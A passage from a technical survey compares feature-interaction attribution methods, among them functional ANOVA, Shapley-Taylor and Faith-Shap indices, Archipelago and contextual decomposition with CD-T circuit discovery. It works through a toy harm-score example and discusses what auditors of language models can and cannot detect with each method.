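Until recently, researchers had no general formula for the decomposition's terms when features are correlated, and relied on computationally intensive sampling. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) derives one for features with a finite number of possible values, whatever their correlations. Each term is built from patterns of plus and minus signs divided by the probability of each combination of values, with coefficients found by solving a system of linear equations. When the probabilities are known and there are up to roughly 10,000 possible combinations, the method can recover every interaction with ordinary computing resources. It took half a second on a dataset with 1,728 combinations and 54 seconds on one with 12,960.

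The solution is unique only if every combination can occur. Suppose the data contain prompts with A, prompts with B and prompts with neither, but none with both. There are then three kinds of prompt but four terms to fit (a mean, two main effects and an interaction), so the mean and main effects alone can reproduce any outputs. Ferrere and colleagues recommend leaving out the interaction as the simplest choice. For the harm score, that would mean reporting no interaction because nobody had tried the dangerous combination. They point out that any similar decomposition has this problem because it comes from the data.

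On larger datasets, the method has to stop after a limited number of terms. Main effects alone reproduced a model that classifies mushrooms almost perfectly. For a transformer that classifies poker hands, their R² was only 0.003. This makes sense because a hand's value depends on how the cards match, and one card by itself reveals very little.

For continuous features, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, prove that every term has exactly one stable expansion in an explicit set of building-block functions. The proof assumes that the features lie in a bounded box and that their probability density stays above some positive minimum throughout it. The terms can then be computed by estimating coefficients, although the paper leaves open how quickly the estimates converge. On six datasets of ordinary tabular data, main effects and pairs (sometimes main effects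 alone) gave an R² above 0.8 for every model tested. As the rare-cue calculation shows, an R² this high does not rule out a severe interaction that seldom occurs.

Neither result solves the problem for raw text, where most strings of words never occur. Tests that mask words avoid this problem by treating the choice of which words to mask as random, instead of the text itself.

### Masking by coin flips

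Suppose an auditor flips a fair coin for each word in a prompt to decide whether to keep or mask it. The words may be correlated in ordinary language, but the coin flips are independent, and every combination of kept and masked words is equally likely. All the convenient properties of fANOVA therefore hold again.

In this setting, fANOVA is identical to a Fourier transform, as Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, explain. An ordinary Fourier transform writes a signal as a sum of waves. Here, the "wave" for a group S is a function that equals +1 if the mask keeps an even number of the group's features and −1 if it keeps an odd number. To get the group's coefficient, one multiplies the value function by this sign for every subset and takes the average. For cues A and B, the eight subsets in the original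 table give

(0 − 0 − 0 + 2 + 10 − 2 − 2 + 12) / 8 = 2.5

The variance of the interaction is 6.25, the square of its coefficient. If only a few coefficients are large, signal-processing algorithms can look for them without running the model on every subset.

Masking words by fair coin flips also exposes every pair of features equally. A prompt of 100 words has 4,950 pairs, and both words of any given pair remain in a quarter of the masked prompts, however rare that pair is in deployment, so the auditor doesn't need to guess which pair is dangerous. This advantage shrinks for larger groups, because a given set of ten words remains complete in only about one mask in 1,000.

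The other drawback is that the results mostly describe prompts with about half their words missing. For a 100-word prompt, about 96% of the masks keep between 40 and 60 words. A model may behave differently on such fragments than on the original, so a good fit to coin-flip masks needs a separate check on more complete prompts.

### From fANOVA terms to Shapley values

Shapley values are a summary of the fANOVA terms. One divides each term equally among the features in its group, and a feature's Shapley value is the total of its shares:

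Shapley value of i = sum of f_S(x) / |S| over all groups S that contain i

For the prompt with all three cues and fair coins, A receives 3.75, which is its main effect of 2.5 plus half of the interaction. B also receives 3.75, and C receives 1. These add up to 8.5, the difference between the score of 12 and the mean of 3.5.

The earlier Shapley values were 5, 5 and 2 because the baseline was an empty prompt. If the distribution consists only of that empty prompt, A and B have no main effects, their interaction is 10, and each gets half of it. Both calculations use the same rule and the same method of sharing, so the distribution accounts for the whole difference.

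*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) uses this connection to argue that most of the difficulty with SHAP lies in choosing a reference distribution and deciding how many of the 2^n averages to compute. It also notes that the terms SHAP divides among the features are true fANOVA effects only if the averages treat the features as independent.

### A common framework

The same terms can describe many other attribution methods. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) arranges them along two main axes. One axis is what replaces a removed feature, which can be a fixed baseline, a value sampled without regard to the other features (the marginal version), or a value sampled to be consistent with them (the conditional version).

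The other axis is how much of the interactions a score includes. A pure effect excludes interactions with features outside the group, a partial effect includes a share of them, and a full effect includes all of them. With an empty prompt as the baseline, A's pure effect is 0 (the result of adding A alone), its partial effect is 5 (the Shapley value) and its full effect is 10 (the result of leave-one-out). The same distinction applies to groups. A pair's pure interaction is its fANOVA term, and its full interaction adds the terms of every larger group that contains the pair. Users also choose whether to explain one output, the variance across inputs or the model's performance.

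Fumagalli and colleagues applied several of these scores to a sentiment model's prediction for the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect and a positive Shapley value. The difference may come from the word's strong positive pairwise interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable". Someone who saw only one of these single-word scores could draw the wrong conclusion about the word.

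They also tested a model with four features, one of which had no influence on the output. When the features had a correlation of 0.9, the conditional version gave the irrelevant feature a pure effect as large as those of the others. This is another reason for an overseer to be wary of the conditional version. Hierarchical orthogonality avoids this fault if every combination of feature values can occur. In a test case in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, the exact component for an irrelevant correlated feature is zero.

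Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, prove more generally that any attribution method that works by removing features amounts to choosing which behaviour to explain, how to decompose the model and how to weight the pieces when combining them. This holds even for methods that were not designed with game theory in mind. When two such methods disagree about a prompt, an auditor can therefore check which of these choices differs before deciding that one method is wrong.

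### The cost of the terms

With n features, fANOVA has 2^n terms, one for each subset of features. For 20 features, stopping at pairs reduces the number of terms from over a million to 211, and stopping at triples reduces it to 1,351. But a 1,000-token prompt has almost 500,000 pairs of tokens.

With a fixed baseline, one model pass gives the value for one subset of features, so a pair's interaction takes four passes. The marginal and conditional versions average over many passes per subset. Fumagalli and colleagues used 512 background samples for the marginal version. At that rate, a pair's interaction takes about 2,000 passes, and computing every subset of 20 features would take more than 500 million. The passes can be reused for other terms, and a regression can estimate many terms from one shared sample.

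Herren and colleagues observe that machine learning models usually take little compute to run but have many features, while engineering simulations take a lot of compute but have few features. Large language models have both difficulties, since they take a lot of compute and have many features. *META-ANOVA* (2024) reduces the computation by screening out unnecessary interactions before fitting the decomposition, which allows it to include some higher-order interactions.

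The error from capping the interaction order also depends on the input distribution. Suppose three cues cause ten points of harm only when all three are present. On a prompt with all three, the mean, main effects and pairwise interactions together predict 8.75 of the ten points if each cue appears in half of the test prompts, but only 0.3 if each appears in 1%.

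## The Shapley-Taylor interaction index

Functional ANOVA averages over a distribution of inputs that the auditor has to choose. With a fixed baseline, the Shapley-Taylor index doesn't need one. Like the Shapley value, it starts from an empty prompt and adds features in random order, but it scores groups of features as well as single ones.

### The definition

The user first picks the order of explanation, k, which is the size of the largest groups to score. With k = 2, every feature and every pair gets a score. The term δ_S(T) is the interaction of the group S when the features in T are already present, computed with the same alternating signs as in the original formula for cues A and B.

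A group S with fewer than k features gets δ_S(∅), its interaction when no other features are present. For a single feature, this is the change from adding it to an empty prompt. A group S with exactly k features gets the average of δ_S(T) over all orderings of the features, where T is the set of features that come before every member of S.

Dhamdhere and colleagues derive a closed form for these largest groups:

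score of S = (k/n) · sum of δ_S(T) / (n−1 choose |T|) over every T that shares no feature with S

Here n is the total number of features, |T| is the number already present, and "n−1 choose |T|" is the number of ways to pick |T| items from n−1. When k = 1, the formula gives the Shapley value.

At order two in the running example, cues A and B each score 0 and cue C scores 2. For the pair A–B, C comes before both cues in a third of the orderings, so the background is cue C with weight ⅓ and the empty prompt with weight ⅔. The interaction is 10 in both cases, so the pair scores 10. The other two pairs score 0, and all the scores add up to 12, the harm score of the full prompt.

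Dhamdhere and colleagues computed pair scores for a sentiment model on 100 film reviews. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction from the negation made up 78% of the total change in the model's output. For a model that answers questions about a passage, the pair scores showed which words it had matched, such as "percentage" in a question with "percent" in the passage. Earlier analyses had shown only whether the model ignored important question words.

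### Five axioms

Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that the Shapley-Taylor index is the only one that satisfies five axioms. Four of them extend the Shapley value's axioms to groups. Linearity (scores add when value functions do) and symmetry (relabelling the features only relabels the scores) carry over directly. Under the dummy axiom, a feature that adds the same amount in every context gets that amount as its own score, and every larger group containing it gets zero, as with cue C. Efficiency now applies to the total score of all groups of up to k features.

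Once groups also get scores, many indices satisfy these four axioms. The fifth axiom, interaction distribution, singles out one. It concerns pure AND rules, which produce some amount c when every member of a group is present and nothing otherwise. Any smaller group within it that has fewer than k members gets no share of c, so at order two a single cue gets no credit for an interaction.

The uniqueness proof uses the fact that any value function is a sum of AND rules, one for each group of features. The harm score, for instance, is a one-cue rule worth 2 plus a two-cue rule worth 10. By linearity, it is enough to find the scores for a single AND rule with m features and worth c. If m is at most k, the whole group gets all of c. If m is larger, only its subgroups of size k can have nonzero scores. Symmetry makes these scores equal and efficiency makes them add up to c, so each subgroup gets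 c / (m choose k).

### The Taylor series

A Taylor series describes a function using its derivatives at one point. If one stops after a few terms, a remainder accounts for everything left out. To see the connection, suppose each cue stays in the prompt independently with probability t, and let g(t) be the average harm. In the running example,

g(t) = 2t + 10t²

because C is present with probability t, and A and B are both present with probability t². The first-order term at t = 0 has a coefficient of 2, which is C's score. The remainder is the integral of (1 − t) · g″(t) from 0 to 1, or 20(1 − t) integrated over that range, which is 10. This is the score of the pair A–B.

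In general, the scores below order k come from derivatives at the empty prompt, and the order-k scores divide up the remainder. The factor (1 − t) gives more weight to sparse prompts. Any other feature has a one-in-three chance of coming before both members of a pair, so in a 14-word prompt, a pair's background contains on average only four of the other 12 words. This is a drawback for an investigator who wants to know how two words interact in a nearly complete prompt.

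### Rules that need three cues

Now suppose the harm score is 12 when A, B and C are all present and 0 otherwise. At order two, each cue scores 0 and each of the three pairs scores 4. The pair A–B scores 4 because its interaction is 12 when C is already present, which has a weight of ⅓, and 0 when C is absent. Adding up the scores for a prompt with only A and B would therefore predict a harm score of 4, when the true score is 0.

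A very different rule gives exactly the same scores. Suppose any two cues are enough for the full 12 points and a third adds nothing. More generally, let each single cue give 0, each pair give t, and all three give 12. The score of a pair is then

⅔ t + ⅓ (12 − 2t) = 4

and t cancels, much as it did for the Shapley value of two cues. The order-two index cannot tell an auditor whether two of the cues are harmless together or already do all the damage.

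Raising the order to three solves this. For the rule that needs all three cues, the index then assigns 12 to the triple and nothing to any smaller group. For the any-two rule, it assigns 12 to each pair and −24 to the triple, which corrects for counting the same 12 points three times. However, the auditor doesn't know in advance how high the order has to be. At order two, a ten-cue rule worth 12 points would appear as 45 pairs worth 0.27 each, which would be easy to mistake for noise.

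### The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap

The older Shapley interaction index treats a group of features as one feature. It adds this combined feature and the others in random order, measures the group's interaction given the features already added, and averages over the orders. Its scores for single features are ordinary Shapley values. It satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom but not efficiency. In the running example, the cues score 5, 5 and 2 and the pair A–B scores 10, for a total of 22 on a prompt whose harm score is 12. For an AND rule with n features, the pair scores alone add up to n/2 times the output.

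*FAITH-SHAP* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead defines the scores as those that best predict the model's output across all subsets of features, where the prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of all groups inside it. The scores come from a weighted regression that must be exact for the empty and full prompts. The paper proves that only one index of this kind satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency. In the running example, this index agrees with Shapley-Taylor because there are no interactions above order two. The table shows where the three indices differ, for rules that all give 12 points when the three cues are present.

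| Rule | Shapley-Taylor: each cue, each pair | Shapley interaction index: each cue, each pair | Faith-Shap: each cue, each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three cues needed | 0, 4 | 4, 6 | −2, 6 |
| Any two cues enough | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Plain sum, 4 per cue | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |

At order two, Shapley-Taylor gives the same scores for "all three" and "any two", while Faith-Shap and the Shapley interaction index give the same scores for "any two" and a plain sum. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the Shapley interaction index because, under majority rules like "any two", it gives every pair zero and the triple a strange negative score. The first criticism applies equally to Faith-Shap. The second applies to Shapley-Taylor at order three, which also gives the triple −24.

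Faith-Shap predicts better. For the rule that needs all three cues, its order-two scores have an R² of 0.81 over the eight subsets, compared with 0.62 for Shapley-Taylor. But its individual scores are harder to interpret. No cue reduces harm under this rule, yet each has a score of −2, which only offsets the pair scores.

Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley-Taylor assigns too much value to the largest groups and measures everything smaller against an empty background. In their example, up to 11 people can work on a task. One person alone earns nothing, while a larger team earns 1 unit per person, minus 0.2 for every pair of members because people sometimes fail to cooperate. A team of five earns 3 units, but the full team of 11 earns 0. Every Shapley-Taylor score at order two is zero, while Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.19, close to the true values of 1 and −0.2.

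The example is contrived because it depends on the full team earning nothing, but the underlying problem matters for language models. At order two, a word's own score depends on just two inputs, an empty prompt and a prompt containing only that word, and both are unlike anything the model normally receives. Faith-Shap seems the better choice for predicting the effects of new ablations.

### Importance and attribution

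*How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) raises a more basic objection, that the importance of an interaction is not the same as its attribution. In its example, a sentiment model rates the phrase "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". Shapley-Taylor gives the pair "bad" and "awful" a positive value, although both words make the review more negative. The value is positive because the words are redundant, so once one is present, the other lowers the model's sentiment score by less than it would alone. A reader could easily take the positive value to mean that the pair raises the sentiment score.

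Their alternative, Archipelago, separates the two tasks. ArchDetect finds features that interact, and ArchAttribute scores a group S by how much the model's output changes when the whole group is added to the baseline, v(S) − v(∅). In a test on film reviews, the highest and lowest tenth of ArchAttribute's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings of phrases, compared with 0.29 for Shapley-Taylor and −0.02 for the Shapley interaction index. The two Shapley methods, however, could score only pairs.

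A defender of Shapley-Taylor can reply that its scores already contain the group's total effect. Under the OR rule, either cue alone gives the full ten points, and Shapley-Taylor gives 10 to each cue and −10 to the pair. These add up to 10, which is ArchAttribute's score for the pair. The Shapley-Taylor scores can't be recovered from ArchAttribute's, because ArchAttribute gives the pair 10 under the AND rule, the OR rule and the plain sum. ArchDetect can rule out the plain sum, but it can't distinguish AND from OR because it squares the interaction. An overseer needs that distinction to decide whether deleting one cue would be enough.

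The comparison with human ratings is also a poor test for oversight. Tsang and colleagues want explanations that agree with people's prior beliefs, but an overseer looks for cases where the model does something people wouldn't expect. Models trained on formal languages, whose rules researchers know in advance, offer a more direct test. The objection is still right about presentation, so a report that lists an interaction should also give the group's total effect to keep readers from mistaking redundancy for a change of sign.

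Archipelago has a stronger case for finding interactions. ArchDetect measures each pair against only two backgrounds, one with every other feature present and one with every other feature removed. In tests on three artificial functions, each with a rule requiring 20 features at once, it ranked every interacting pair above every non-interacting one. Shapley-Taylor did little better than chance on two of the functions. It detects a pair's interaction within a 20-feature rule only when the other 18 features come before both, which happens in one of every 190 orderings.

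However, these functions suited ArchDetect's choice of backgrounds. Suppose A and B cause harm only when C is present and an instruction to follow company policy is absent. The full prompt contains the instruction and the empty prompt lacks C, so ArchDetect would find no interaction between A and B.

### The cost in model passes

Like exact Shapley values, exact order-k scores require the model's output on every subset of features. With a fixed baseline, this means 16,384 passes for 14 features and about a million for 20. Scores below order k need far fewer passes. When k is two, for example, the single-feature scores need only one pass per feature and one for the empty prompt.

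The simplest way to reduce the number of passes is permutation sampling, which uses a random sample of orderings instead of all of them. But each pair needs its own background, so one ordering of 14 features takes 106 different passes to update the 91 pair scores once. Tsai and colleagues counted the passes needed to bring the average squared error of the pair scores below 0.001. For 15-word film reviews, Shapley-Taylor took about 2,800 passes with permutation sampling, while Faith-Shap took about 900 with regression. Computing either index exactly would have taken 32,768. The 0.001 threshold corresponds to a typical error of about 0.03 in the model's predicted probability, which is small enough to find a strong negation but too large to find a rule whose effect is divided among dozens of pairs.

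*SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) uses each pass through the model to update every score, so the model doesn't have to be run separately for each pair. It does this by rewriting the index as a weighted sum of the model's outputs on all subsets. An output's weight in a group's score depends only on the size of the subset and how many of the group's members it contains. The estimates are right on average, their variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, and for Shapley-Taylor they still add up to the correct total.

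On 14-word film reviews, SHAP-IQ was clearly more accurate than permutation sampling for Shapley-Taylor, but regression was more accurate for Faith-Shap. On artificial functions with 30 features, SHAP-IQ was the most accurate for all three indices. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that no estimation method is best in every case.

Higher-order interactions remain difficult to estimate. According to *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), SHAP-IQ's variance grows with the square of the model's output, and the problem worsens at higher orders. Regression methods such as KernelSHAP-IQ are accurate but need an impractical number of passes to fit so many terms. For long prompts, researchers therefore usually search for a few large interactions instead of estimating them all.

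### Tensor networks

Hasegawa and Okada (2025), in *Interaction Tensor SHAP*, argue that the computation is exponential because of how the value function is stored, not because of the index itself. The function's outputs for all subsets of n features form a table with 2^n entries. A tensor train stores such a table as a chain of small arrays, one per feature, and multiplying along the chain recovers any entry. Hasegawa and Okada show that the Shapley-Taylor weights can be stored this way for any fixed order. If the value function can be too, and its arrays are small, enough processors working in parallel can compute each score in time that grows with the square of log n.

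This doesn't remove the computational burden for neural networks, because a language model is not already in the form of a tensor train. Someone would have to build one from the model's outputs, and Hasegawa and Okada acknowledge that the arrays may grow exponentially with the number of features. They also prove that the calculation is #P-hard for general tensor networks, which makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. Their paper contains no experiments on neural networks.

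An earlier result suggests that the choice of format is not the only source of the difficulty. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Even single-feature Shapley values are hard to compute for these networks when the number of layers is fixed. The calculation takes polynomial time if the width is fixed instead, but modern language models are thousands of units wide. The theorem does not cover transformers directly, but it gives little reason to expect them to be easier.

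One can instead fit a tensor network to the model and explain the tensor network. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2025) did this for small neural networks with eight to ten inputs. Each fit took about 250 model passes and was used for 100 nearby inputs. The Shapley interaction index was then computed exactly for the tensor network, but not for the original model. On a diabetes dataset, the cosine similarity to the original model's true scores (1 means a perfect match in direction) was 0.99 for single features, 0.64 for pairs and 0.14 for triples. Fitting errors can compound like this because an interaction score combines several outputs. If the fit is off by at most ε on any subset, a pair's score can be off by up to 4ε and a triple's by up to 8ε.

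## Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition uses a model's weights and activations as well as its outputs, while functional ANOVA and the Shapley-Taylor index use only the outputs. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced the method for LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time and were standard for language tasks before transformers. The user chooses a group of features, such as the words of a phrase, and a single augmented run through the network produces a score for the group.

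### Splitting the activations

The method splits each activation vector into two vectors that sum to it. β is the part due to a chosen group of features, and γ is the remainder. At the input, the embeddings of the chosen words go entirely into β, and all other embeddings go into γ. Each layer then needs a rule for turning the β and γ it receives into a β and γ for its own output. The β from the last layer is the group's score.

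Products matter most for interactions. An LSTM contains gates, which multiply one activation by another to control how much information passes through. If both activations are split, their product has four terms:

(β₁ + γ₁)(β₂ + γ₂) = β₁β₂ + β₁γ₂ + γ₁β₂ + γ₁γ₂

Only the first term comes from the chosen features alone, so Murdoch and colleagues keep it in β and put the other three in γ. The cross terms, which mix the phrase with its context, therefore count as part of the remainder.

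Nonlinear activation functions such as tanh can't be split by applying them to each input separately, because tanh(β + γ) is not tanh(β) + tanh(γ). The method instead gives each input its Shapley value, which is the average change in the function's output when that input is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the inputs. There are at most four inputs, so this takes little computation.

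Finding the interaction between cues A and B takes three decompositions, one for A, one for B and one for both together. The interaction is the pair's score minus the two single scores. This subtraction recovers the cross term between A and B because that term is in β when both cues are chosen but in the remainder when only one is.

Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on negation in film reviews, such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting". They subtracted the scores of the negation and of the words it negated from the score of the whole phrase. The resulting interaction scores clearly separated positive from negative cases, whereas leave-one-out scores for the two groups overlapped around zero. In the phrase "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition also gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. The four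 older methods compared gave "favorite" a neutral or negative score.

### Choosing the rules

Some cross terms can be included in β instead of the remainder. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) count 15 cross terms in the LSTM's main update. The original rules assign five of them to β, which they argue loses relevant information. In "The boys near the car greet", the form of the verb depends only on "boys", but the words in between determine when the model needs a verb. They therefore moved some of the other cross terms into β.

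Jumelet and colleagues also changed the treatment of biases, the constants a layer adds regardless of its input. Murdoch and colleagues had always placed the bias first in the averaging because this improved their results. Jumelet and colleagues found that this gave biases too much credit, so they averaged over all orders instead. They noticed the problem only after peer review, and the correction changed their exact numbers but not their conclusions.

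Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended the method to other kinds of network, including image classifiers. When a direct extension performed poorly on a deep classifier, they changed two rules. The first change concerns linear layers, which multiply their input by a weight matrix W and add a bias b. The bias is now shared in proportion to the size of each part's contribution:

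β′ = Wβ + b × |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

The rest of the bias goes to γ. The second change concerns ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The new β is ReLU(β), and the new γ is ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β).

Singh and colleagues justified these changes by their results. The heat maps became less noisy, and regions of the image that should not have mattered no longer received enormous scores. The changes had little effect on smaller models. Judging changes by their results is a sensible way to make a method usable, but a heat map that looks right to people is weak evidence that the new rules assign scores to the right features.

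The same work includes a search for groups of words, which starts with single words and repeatedly extends the most promising groups by one neighbouring word. In one misclassified film review, it scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer phrase about failing to rise above the ordinary as negative. The error appeared only when the two phrases were joined, which suggests that the model had wrongly learned a positive interaction between them. The search avoids scoring every pair, but it can join cues A and B only by including all the text between them, so two cues at opposite ends of a long prompt would be hard to find.

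### The transformer version

In a transformer, each attention head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The head scores how well one token's query matches another's key, then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. It outputs the weighted average of the values.

Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, split only the values and left the attention weights whole, which was simpler and still seemed reliable. The later version of the method, known as CD-T, splits every step. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, give these rules:

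1. Queries, keys and values come from linear layers, so each gets a β and a γ under the proportional bias rule.
2. The chosen part of an attention score is the product of the chosen key and the chosen query, divided by the square root of the key's length. The remainder is the true score minus this part.
3. The chosen part of the attention weights is the softmax of the chosen scores alone. The remainder is the true weights minus this part.
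4. The chosen part of the head's output is the chosen weights multiplied by the chosen values. The remainder is again everything else.
5. A final linear layer follows, with its bias shared in proportion.

At every product, any term that mixes chosen features with others goes into the remainder. Biases aside, β is what the head would compute if it received only the chosen part of its input.

A small example shows how much the rules matter. Suppose the query of cue B's token matches cue A's key, so the token attends to A with a weight of 0.9 and to itself with a weight of 0.1. A's value is 10 and B's value is 0, so the output is 9. Without the match, both weights would be 0.5.

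Under the later rules, A alone scores 5 because B's query is not part of the chosen input, so the chosen scores are all zero and softmax spreads the weight evenly. B alone scores 0 and the pair scores 9, which makes the interaction 4. Under the earlier rules, the weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1 whatever the user chooses, so A alone scores 9, B alone 0 and the pair 9, which makes the interaction 0. The later rules seem clearly better here, because their interaction score reflects that B's query directs attention to A.

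Hsu and colleagues describe their equations as free of approximation. β and γ do add up exactly to the real activation, but so would many other splits. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, a 2020 paper, calls the original method only an approximation because words interact in nonlinear ways.

CD-T can become numerically unstable when β and γ have opposite signs at some position, so it sets one of them to zero and the other to their sum. For example, a chosen part of 8 and a remainder of −6 would become 2 and 0. This could matter to an overseer because it hides that the two had opposing effects, as they would when one cue suppresses the effect of another.

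### One function, two constructions

This example does not appear in any of these papers, but it follows from their rules. Let a be 1 if cue A is present and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for cue B. One network computes the harm score as 10 × a × b, using a product gate. Another computes it as 10 × ReLU(a + b − 1). Both give 10 when both cues are present and 0 otherwise, so testing their outputs on these prompts could not tell them apart.

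In the product network, choosing A alone leaves b in the remainder, so the product is a cross term and A scores 0. B also scores 0 and the pair scores 10, so the interaction is 10.

In the ReLU network, A and B each contribute 1 before the bias of −1. If only A is chosen, the two contributions are equal in size, so each part receives half of the bias. A's part is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and multiplying by 10 gives a score of 5. B alone also gets 5. If both are chosen, their part is 2 − 1 = 1, which gives a score of 10. The interaction is therefore 10 − 5 − 5 = 0.

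Other ways of handling the bias give other answers for the same ReLU network.

| How the network computes the AND rule | Where the bias goes | A | B | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product gate | No bias | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| ReLU | Shared in proportion | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| ReLU | All to the chosen part | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| ReLU, averaged over orders | All to the remainder | 10 | 10 | 15 | −5 |

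The last row uses the original rules as summarised in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2019). Those rules give the pair more credit than the whole output, which suggests that the cues are redundant, but the harm requires both.

The proportional rule also gives this network the same scores as networks that compute different functions. For example, an OR network can compute 10 × (a + b − ReLU(a + b − 1)). Under proportional sharing, A and B again score 5 each, the pair scores 10 and the interaction is 0. A plain sum, 5a + 5b, gives the same four numbers, so an overseer who saw only them could not tell how deleting cue A would change the output.

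Functional ANOVA and the Shapley-Taylor index depend only on outputs, so they give the same results for the product network and the ReLU network when the baseline or input distribution is the same. Contextual decomposition's results also depend on the network's implementation and the decomposition rules. The method can be useful for studying how a network computes something, but a zero interaction doesn't mean that the cues affect the output separately.

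Modern language models often contain gated layers, which multiply two activations, so a product like the one in the first network is realistic. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software library that includes CD-T, uses approximations for the cross terms in these layers and for rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding token order.

### Scores that depend on the other words

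For the subtraction to measure an interaction, A's own score should not depend on whether B is present. Jin and colleagues point out that contextual decomposition fails this condition, because β depends on γ through the activation functions in the original rules and through the bias in the rules of Singh and colleagues. In the ReLU network, A scores 5 when B is in the prompt, but when B is absent, A's part gets the whole bias and its score falls to 0.

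Jin and colleagues propose averaging a phrase's score over other possible contexts, using a language model to generate 20 samples with up to ten neighbouring words replaced. On film reviews classified by BERT, the averaged scores had a correlation of 0.60 with human ratings of phrases, compared with 0.31 for the original rules and 0.37 for those of Singh and colleagues. Simply masking the phrase in the full sentence gave a correlation of 0.41.

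These tests measure agreement with people and predate CD-T, but they give little reason to trust the older rules on transformers. The proposed fix also brings back averaging over backgrounds, which contextual decomposition was meant to avoid.

### Searching for circuits

Hsu and colleagues used CD-T to look for circuits, which are small sets of a model's components responsible for particular behaviours. The algorithm starts from the model's output and measures how much each attention head contributes to it. The heads that contribute most become the new targets, and the algorithm searches for earlier heads that contribute to them. It continues backwards through the network, removing heads that prove unnecessary.

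The user still needs a baseline. For each head, γ starts as the head's average activation over a reference dataset, and β is the difference between its actual activation and that average.

The experiments covered three tasks for which researchers had already found circuits by hand:

- **Indirect object identification:** GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to".
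- **Greater-than:** GPT-2 small completes a sentence about an event's dates with an ending year later than its starting year.
- **Docstring:** A small four-layer transformer predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

Hsu and colleagues compared CD-T with two other methods, ACDC and EAP. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the result too much. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection's activation, which takes far less computation but is less exact. To make the comparison fair, ACDC and EAP scored whole attention heads in these experiments.

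The main measure was ROC AUC, the probability that a random head from the hand-made circuit ranks above a random head from outside it. CD-T averaged 97% across the three tasks, where chance is 50%. CD-T took seconds, while ACDC often took hours and was no more accurate. EAP was about as fast as CD-T and slightly less accurate on two of the tasks, so CD-T's large speed-up is only over ACDC.

CD-T was especially good at finding backup heads, which can take over when other heads fail, and heads that work against the correct answer. Finding backup heads is encouraging for oversight because removing one component at a time tends to miss redundancy.

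The second test measured how much of the full model's performance a circuit kept when the researchers replaced the activations of all heads outside it. CD-T's circuits matched the full model with fewer heads than EAP's on every task, although the hand-made circuits outperformed both at the same size.

As a control, Hsu and colleagues compared their best circuits with random ones. On the first two tasks, CD-T's circuits were more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits containing up to about 60% of the model's components. On Docstring, the same was true for random circuits containing up to about 80% of the components. CD-T's circuits contained 0.4%, 5.5% and 31.3% of the components on the three tasks. Their faithfulness is therefore unlikely to be due to luck, although the researchers repeated the sampling only ten times.

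High average performance can also hide errors. On Docstring, the CD-T circuit kept 88% of the full model's margin in favor of the right answer, but it was right only 57% of the time on prompts that the full model always answered correctly.

### Circuits and interactions

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour has to include both halves of any AND rule the behaviour depends on, so CD-T's results are some evidence that it can find components that matter only together. But the results do not test its interaction scores, because the algorithm scores one head at a time and never computes the interaction of a pair. A circuit is only a list of heads, so it does not show whether two heads are included because both are necessary, because either is sufficient or because their effects add up.

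The relevance score between heads also ignores sign. It divides the size of β by the size of γ, so a head that strongly suppresses an answer looks as relevant as one that strongly supports it. Hsu and colleagues list this as a limitation. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) uses the same unsigned score in adapting CD-T to choose which attention heads to train for languages with little data. The score may be enough for that purpose, but an overseer would want to know whether a head promotes or prevents harm.

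Standard tests of circuits can miss interactions too. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) considers a test that removes the circuit from the model and measures how much the model's behaviour changes. If the circuit contains only one input to an AND gate, removing that input already disables the gate, so the test cannot show that the circuit is missing the other input. The test does reveal a missing input to an OR gate, because that input stays in the model and keeps the gate working.

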